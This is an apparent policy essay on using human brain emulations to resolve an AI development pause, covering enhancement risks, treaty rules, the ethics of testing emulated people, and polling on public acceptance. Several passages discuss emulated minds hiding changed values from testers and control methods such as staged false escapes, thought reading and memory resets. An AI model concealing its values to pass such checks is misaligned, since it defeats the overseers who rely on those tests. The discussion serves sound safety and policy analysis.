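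The argument for starting with a human mind is that people have long experience of judging one another and restraining those they misjudge. Salamon adds that emulated people would be relatively well understood, so much of the safety system could be designed before they existed. But existing safeguards depend on a person having one body, getting tired and eventually dying. If the copy is accurate, which is the least certain part of the argument, a well-chosen person who had not been altered still looks like a safer choice than an AI whose values nobody understands.

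### Making an emulated person smarter

Benson-Tilsen wants many people with cognitive abilities seven standard deviations above the average, which he puts at one person in a trillion. By the same calculation, the most able of the eight billion people alive should be a little above six. A programme that could find and emulate that person would need to add less than one standard deviation to reach seven, but no test can reliably identify ability that extreme.

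The simplest way to enhance an emulation is trial and error. Operators would alter some copies, test them, keep the best and repeat. Shulman suggests imitating the effects of drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes, but expects most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised computer code, and warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast".

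Modifying emulated people to improve their reasoning creates a new alignment problem. The operators would choose copies that did well on tests of reasoning, because they can measure reasoning, and would have to hope that the copies' values stayed the same. A copy whose values had changed might also be clever enough to hide it. Suppose each round of changes had a 2 percent chance of causing a serious, unnoticed change in values. After 20 rounds, the chance of at least one such change would be 33 percent. To keep it below 5 percent, the risk in each round would have to be about one in 400.

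One forum writer proposed leaving a long time between rounds of improvement, so that each generation could work out how to make the next one safely. Another option was to stop after modest gains and use the smarter copies to design safe AI. The writer thought a failure might be less complete than with AI, since partly corrupted human values could still produce a future much better than extinction. But because people are capable of malice, the writer also considered an outcome worse than extinction slightly more likely than with AI.

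A programme could avoid editing emulations by enhancing people before it scanned them. A participant in the same discussion suggested selecting embryos for intelligence while the emulation technology matured. If a crash programme took 38 years, children born in its first few years would be in their thirties when it finished, and other people could judge their character before anyone copied them. If it took 16 years, they would still be teenagers, and it would be wrong to ask them to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain.

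Benson-Tilsen prefers genetic enhancement. It starts with a working human brain, and the size of the skull limits how far it can go. An emulation has no such limit, so one with an error in its values could then become far more powerful.

### Should the pause bind emulated people?

A pause written only with today's AI in mind might not apply to emulated people. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that governments ban AI more advanced than a model called GPT-7 after a series of disasters in the 2030s. In 2080 a company builds a human emulation named Emma, which is legal because the research involves no model that beats GPT-7 on the official benchmarks. The company eventually makes copies of Emma for sale, including special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

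The MIRI draft agreement's definition of AI is too broad, because it includes emulated people. Governments would do better to write separate rules for emulations, if only because, as Salamon points out, emulated researchers could design advanced AI sooner than living ones.

The ban on frontier AI research should apply to emulated people from their first day, with an exception for supervised alignment work. They would also need limits on copying and enhancing themselves. Living people should decide when to relax those limits, because a group that could approve its own enhancement would soon be beyond anyone's control.

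The rules would also depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open emulation technology would be safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, but might otherwise be more dangerous. A 3.5-petabyte emulation could be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in about a month. Thieves would still need somewhere to run it, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could run five copies. They could then force the copies to do the research that the pause forbids.

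### Who would be chosen, and who would hold power

Because scanning destroys the brain, volunteers are likely to be unusually willing to take risks. Those willing to have hundreds of damaged copies made of themselves might be even more unusual. These are poor traits in people who must be cautious on the world's behalf. Choosing from people who had already died and had their brains preserved would avoid some of this bias, although people who arrange preservation are also unusual.

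The first people to be emulated might choose who is emulated next. In one online discussion, a supporter of uploading said that if he were uploaded, he would probably try to upload a lot of "rationalists", members of his own internet community. He meant this as a promise not to keep power for himself, but it also shows why governments would need to decide in advance who would be uploaded next.

If emulations became cheap, Shulman expects that copies of one person could staff an entire army, police force and civil service. Operators could regularly replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that the copies' loyalties never changed. This could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

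The same technique could strengthen a pause. Shulman proposes treaty inspection by joint teams of copies, with each country supplying its own. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would return to a saved state after each visit. A country could therefore show them its most sensitive laboratories without worrying that they would remember its secrets, whereas human auditors could take home a dangerous learning rule. At $350 million a year for each inspector, these inspections would make sense only for the most sensitive sites, and only if every country trusted the computer that ran the inspectors.

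### Their claims as persons

Many of these safety measures would seriously wrong a living person. The company in Bradley and Saad's story makes Emma believe she has escaped, erases her memory when she behaves badly and changes her values until she passes. Bradley and Saad identify ten kinds of wrong in her treatment. The table lists five, with remedies that might help in an emulation programme.

| Safety measure | Wrong done to the person | Partial remedy |
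|---|---|---|
| Staging false escapes and temptations | Deception | Ask volunteers before the scan to accept unannounced tests |
| Reading their thoughts | Surveillance | Limit who may see the records, and why |
| Deleting copies after use | Destruction | Store the copies and guarantee that they will run again |
| Removing unwanted values | Brainwashing | Choose someone else instead of editing the person |
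| Keeping them inside a licensed site | Confinement | Set a time limit and appoint an independent advocate |

Consent would solve less than one might hope. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma could not consent in advance to the process that made her able to consent, and that a deceived person cannot give informed consent. The first objection applies to Emma because the company built her from thousands of people's scans and she began as an incoherent mind. But a copy of one adult volunteer would remember agreeing. The volunteer could even consent to some deception, as patients do when they join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

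An emulated person might change their mind about taking part. People in medical experiments can normally withdraw, but an emulated person who withdrew would still need a computer to live on. The operators could store them instead, which would cost about $840,000 a year at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, compared with $350 million to keep them running. Storage is kinder than deletion only if someone eventually restarts them, and Bradley and Saad ask what would guarantee that.

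Some volunteers might not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Just over a third thought the person survived, and slightly fewer thought the person died. Recruiting only people who believe the person survives would make deletion less objectionable, but it would further narrow the choice of candidates.

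The scale of mistreatment in the story assumes very cheap computing. Emma undergoes about 10 million subjective years of testing in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would take a million copies of her and 20 billion H100s, about 500 times the world's forecast stock for the end of 2026. A real programme would wrong far fewer people, but each would still matter. Uncertainty about consciousness wouldn't excuse the mistreatment either. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's.

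The animals used to develop the technology may also have moral claims. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. On that principle, the emulated mice and monkeys in a crash programme would need protection before any human was emulated.

A pause would remove one common excuse for cutting corners, that a less ethical competitor would get there first, but it would not settle the conflict over emulated people's rights. Courts that recognised them as persons might order their release before the tests were finished. Without that recognition, humanity would be asking people who have no rights to be generous in making its most important decision.

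### How the pause might end

If the emulated people solved alignment, living researchers might be unable to check the solution, since their limitations were the reason for the plan. One writer on AI safety argues that anyone who doubts that even a trustworthy, human-level AI could solve alignment must explain why enhanced humans would do better. Advocates can answer that the emulated people would be more capable than any such AI, but greater capability would also make their work harder to check. Copies of one person would be poor reviewers because they could share the same blind spots. If each reviewer had a 20 percent chance of approving a fatally flawed solution, five independent reviewers would all approve it only 0.03 percent of the time, while five copies with the same blind spot might all approve it nearly 20 percent of the time. The programme would therefore need emulations of several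 very different people, working separately.

A slow restart of AI development would demand less of emulated people. They would inspect laboratories, examine safety cases and recommend small increases in AI capability, while elected governments kept a veto and could halt the restart if something went wrong. Faithful copies of good researchers could do this work without any enhancement. The arrangement would resemble Plan A, with emulated people replacing some of the AI monitors. They could watch a few projects closely, but even at five times human speed they would struggle to keep up with millions of AI agents.

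The emulated people could also become superintelligent themselves through gradual enhancement, while the ban on other AI stayed in place. Any change in their values during enhancement would then affect everyone, and nobody else would be powerful enough to correct it. This ending depends more than the others on getting the scan, the choice of volunteers and every later alteration right.

Finally, the emulated people might report that they could not make superintelligence safe, or that nobody should build it. Governments would then have to maintain the ban and prevent anyone from secretly copying or enhancing emulations. They would also have to decide whether they could switch off the existing emulated people, who would each still cost $350 million a year.

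## Whether the public would accept mind uploading as the goal

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. When psychologists describe mind uploading to people, the average reaction is close to neutral. No published poll appears to have asked whether people would support a pause whose stated purpose was mind uploading, so the evidence is indirect.

### Support for slowing AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the strongest recent evidence, which comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. Two other polls had more direct questions about stopping, but both come from campaigners. One is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The other appeared with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles for keeping people in charge of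 AI.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too quick, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | The same 2,000 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |
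| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe | 69% in favour |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly. But someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, says Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

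None of the questions in the table mentions a pause lasting decades. The questions also cover only the United States, but a worldwide pause would need people in China and elsewhere to at least tolerate it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It says governments should not lift the ban without "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, and the institute has since counted more than 71,000 on its website. The statement shows that people can agree on a ban without agreeing on what should follow it.

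### How people react to mind uploading

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, has led much of the research on moral reactions to uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

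Changing the story had little effect. In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read that the scientist had moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and their judgments did not differ significantly between versions. In another study, of 221 people, it didn't matter whether his heart stopped or kept beating. His brain stopped in both versions, so the study did not test how people would react if the original person survived.

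The participants' attitudes mattered more. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn the scientist, while science fiction fans were more likely to approve. Religious Americans were also more critical, but religion had no separate effect among Finns once the researchers accounted for moral values. Together, these traits explained 9 percent of the variation in one study and about a third in others, so they can't reliably predict what any one person will think.

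Laakasuo and colleagues also conclude that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. However, they describe higher scores on their scale as meaning approval of suicide, which would reverse the result, so it is safer not to rely on this finding.

A larger survey gives a better idea of overall approval. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) showed 1,007 English speakers a similar story online. Approval averaged about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4. It averaged 4.58 among people who believed that consciousness ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some form of afterlife.

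About 65 percent of these participants were atheist or agnostic, so they were less religious than most countries' populations. If 70 percent of a population believed in an afterlife, 20 percent were unsure and 10 percent did not believe, the same averages would give an overall score of 4.04. This assumes believers elsewhere would answer like those in the survey, which may be too optimistic.

The story also makes uploading look better than the emulation plan would. Readers know that the procedure worked and that the same man woke up, which people would argue about in a real case. He experiments only on himself, nobody slices his brain, and no government asks him to decide the future of superintelligence.

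People are much warier of changing human abilities across society. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the widespread use of brain implants that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Thirteen percent thought this would be good for society, 56 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Opinion on editing babies' genes to prevent serious disease was evenly divided, with 30 percent calling it good for society and 30 percent calling it bad. Human enhancement could therefore face nearly as much public opposition as emulation if its stated purpose were greater intelligence rather than health.

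### What neuroscientists would tell the public

A government that asked voters to wait for emulation would need scientists to say that it was possible. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists, and about 22 percent agreed that neuroscience would eventually transfer a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. Only 1.39 percent of the researchers invited responded, so the sample may not represent the field.

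*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a smaller survey of 312 neuroscientists, produced more encouraging answers. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that an ideally preserved brain could, in theory, yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The figure rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded that brain's activity before preservation. One author works for a foundation concerned with preserving people for possible revival.

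The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The 22 percent is the share of people who expected uploading to happen, while the 40 and 62 percent are estimates of the chance that emulation is possible in theory under ideal conditions.

The dates are a bigger problem for the plan. The median respondent to the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a 10 percent chance that a human emulation would exist by 2075, and a 50 percent chance by about 2125. Even the 2075 date is later than the 2043 to 2065 estimated earlier for a crash programme, although the survey did not ask people to assume one. Such doubts could influence the public, because the Future of Life Institute found that Americans ranked international scientific organisations first when asked who should decide the course of advanced AI.

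### Estimating support for the whole plan

Suppose 64 percent of people want a pause and 50 percent accept uploading. Depending on how far the groups overlap, between 14 and 50 percent would hold both views. Some people who disliked uploading might still back the plan because they feared AI more. But if more than about 22 percent of the pause's supporters withdrew when they learned its purpose, and nobody replaced them, support would fall below half.

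Existing poll questions are also ambiguous about emulated people. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. If an emulated person were in charge, some would consider that human control and others would consider it an AI takeover.

A pollster could test this cheaply by describing the same pause to three randomly chosen groups. The first would read that the pause would end when scientists proved AI safe, the second that governments would choose an ending later, and the third that emulated people would decide. Reliably detecting a five-point difference in support between any two groups would take roughly 1,500 people in each, or 4,500 in all. Repeating the questions after respondents read the best arguments on each side would also help, because few people have thought about emulation.

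### Objections to emulating people

**The procedure destroys the brain.** In 2018 Nectome drew wide attention when it proposed preserving the brains of terminally ill people while they were still alive, which would kill them. MIT soon ended its research connection with the company. Scanning only people who had died naturally would avoid asking anyone to die for the programme. But Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that a brain can lose cells and synapses when its blood supply stops before preservation, so the method the public would find easiest to accept might produce less accurate emulations.

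**The copy might not be the same person.** On one view, a person survives wherever their memories and character continue, while on another, survival requires the same living brain or body. Copying is a problem for the first view because two emulations started from one scan would both remember being the original. They would then live separate lives, and two different people cannot both be the person who was scanned. Laakasuo and colleagues wrote their story so that only one version of the scientist existed.

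In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and just over a quarter thought the person would survive. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to escape death, but less serious for the emulation plan, which needs a copy with the original's judgment and character whether or not the original survives.

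**The copy might not be conscious.** Some researchers think reproducing the brain's computations would be enough for consciousness. Others think the hardware would also have to reproduce the physical interactions between the brain's parts, according to *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving and reviving people. In the survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues, about 35 percent of neuroscientists agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on a different physical substrate.

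An unconscious emulation might still do excellent alignment research, but people might refuse to let something that felt nothing decide their future. If it were conscious, it would have moral claims of its own.

**Few people could be uploaded.** Each emulated person would cost an estimated $350 million a year, so 100 of them would cost $35 billion a year, and that is only one for every 80 million people alive. Voters could reasonably distrust a programme that offered so few people a kind of afterlife and power over everyone else. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Americans put concentration of power among their highest-rated reasons against advanced AI.

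Evidence about who likes the idea won't reassure them. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that people with more Machiavellian personalities, who are readier to manipulate others, looked more favourably on uploading, but it found no such link with psychopathy. Its sample of 1,007 people appears to be the same as the 2023 survey's, so it is not independent evidence about the public. Governments could answer part of the objection by forbidding private emulation during the pause and choosing candidates for emulation in public.

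**Uploading would remake human beings.** *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, says that spirit and matter form a single nature in human beings. It criticises transhumanism, the movement to overcome biological limits through technology, for treating the body as an obstacle. On this view, a copy without the body could not be the whole person. A 2019 statement of principles organised by the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm says that people should not assign human identity, worth or moral agency to technology. Neither document addresses emulation as a way to end a pause on AI, but both give believers reasons to reject that plan.

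Religious opinion varies, and there are Christian and Mormon transhumanist associations. The survey of online participants also found a modest gap of 0.67 points between those who believed in an afterlife and those who didn't. Religious organisations may therefore oppose uploading more strongly than many of their members do.

Secular critics have similar worries. Laakasuo and colleagues cite Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and openly appealed to his own disgust when he condemned such technology. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued that enhancement threatens equal rights, which he says rest on a shared human nature. His argument is harder to dismiss, since a society would have to decide whether a person who could be copied a thousand times should have a thousand votes.

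Opinion could change during a long pause. In 1969 most Americans in one poll thought that fertilisation in a laboratory was against God's will, but by 1978, after the first such baby was born, most approved of it. But more than 80 percent of Americans have called human cloning morally wrong in Gallup's polls since 2001. Laboratory fertilisation gave many families children they badly wanted. Emulation would probably need to offer ordinary people a comparable benefit, such as treatments for brain disease, to gain similar acceptance.

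### A coalition that disagrees about transhumanism

Supporters of AI restrictions range from people who want to preserve human life as it is to people who hope to transform it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the pope on AI.

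The disagreement is visible among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". PauseAI endorsed it, as did Joe Allen of the group Humans First, who wrote a book attacking transhumanism. Other endorsers include Malo Bourgon, whose 2024 strategy update for MIRI had reported its leaders' preference for emulation or enhancement, and someone who works at Foresight Institute, which has held workshops on brain emulation.

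The declaration also says that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". An emulated person would count as AI under the broad definition in the MIRI draft agreement, and a faithful emulation would have a strong claim to personhood. Governments that combined the two texts would forbid the technology that MIRI's leaders hoped might end the ban. Bourgon may not regard an emulation as AI, and people can endorse a broad declaration without agreeing with every reading of it. But lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule covers emulations, and coalition members would probably give them opposite advice.

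People who already took AI risk seriously split the same way when they discussed MIRI's update online. Some wanted people to accept their mortality, and others hoped for life extension. The two groups could campaign together against frontier AI, but they would disagree once a government considered funding human emulation.

Some of the plan's advocates might accept losing the support of people who would never back uploading. That could hurt the plan even if those people were a small share of the public, because religious organisations and unions have members in many electoral districts and experience in lobbying. Advocates of emulation are few, and the treaty would need support from successive governments for decades.

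### Three ways to present the plan

Advocates could announce emulation as the goal, leave the ending open, or pay for the research as medical neuroscience.

| Approach | What supporters would gain | What they would risk |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal openly | Public consent to the actual plan, and a mandate to fund it | Losing supporters who reject uploading |
| Leave the ending undecided | The broadest coalition for a pause | Starting emulation late, or never agreeing to start |
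| Fund it as medical neuroscience | Early research with benefits that people already want | A loss of trust if planners hide the larger purpose |

Announcing the goal would show early whether the public would accept it. If voters rejected it, governments could choose human enhancement, AI-assisted safety research or an open-ended pause before spending decades on emulation. But few people have considered the idea yet, and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. An announcement now might also turn the debate about a pause into one about immortality.

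The MIRI draft agreement leaves the ending undecided, so people with opposing hopes can support the same halt. This is honest if governments haven't decided, but it would be misleading if officials had privately chosen emulation and told religious supporters that no such plan existed. MIRI's leaders have already published their preference, so opponents could quote it even if the treaty didn't mention it.

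Medical funding is justified in its own right, because maps of the brain and studies of how neurons change could help researchers understand dementia and memory loss. Funders could honestly support that work for both medicine and emulation if they stated both purposes. However, medicine could justify only part of the cost of a crash programme, which would be at least 220 times the initial funding for the American brain-mapping programme BRAIN CONNECTS. Most of the money would go towards emulating a person, which few patients would need.

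Concealing the purpose would be wrong, and it would probably fail. The research would involve thousands of people over many years, and anyone could compare its projects with what advocates of emulation have already written. If the truth came out halfway through, opponents of the pause could say the treaty had been a pretext for mind uploading. Even supporters who liked the goal would have reason to doubt what officials said about the safety of the first emulated people.

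The most promising compromise is to agree on the pause first, publicly list emulation as one possible way to end it, and require separate approval before anyone scans a human brain for emulation. Medical and animal research could continue in the meantime. On the crash schedule, an emulated mouse that could learn would arrive at least nine years before the first emulated person. Voters could then judge an actual animal emulation and have a long debate without delaying the programme much.

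That delay in seeking approval is risky. If there were an even chance that voters would refuse, the plan's overall chance of success would halve, however well the science went. A refusal would also come after years of waiting and leave governments with a pause but no agreed way to end it, though some of the pause's supporters would prefer that outcome.
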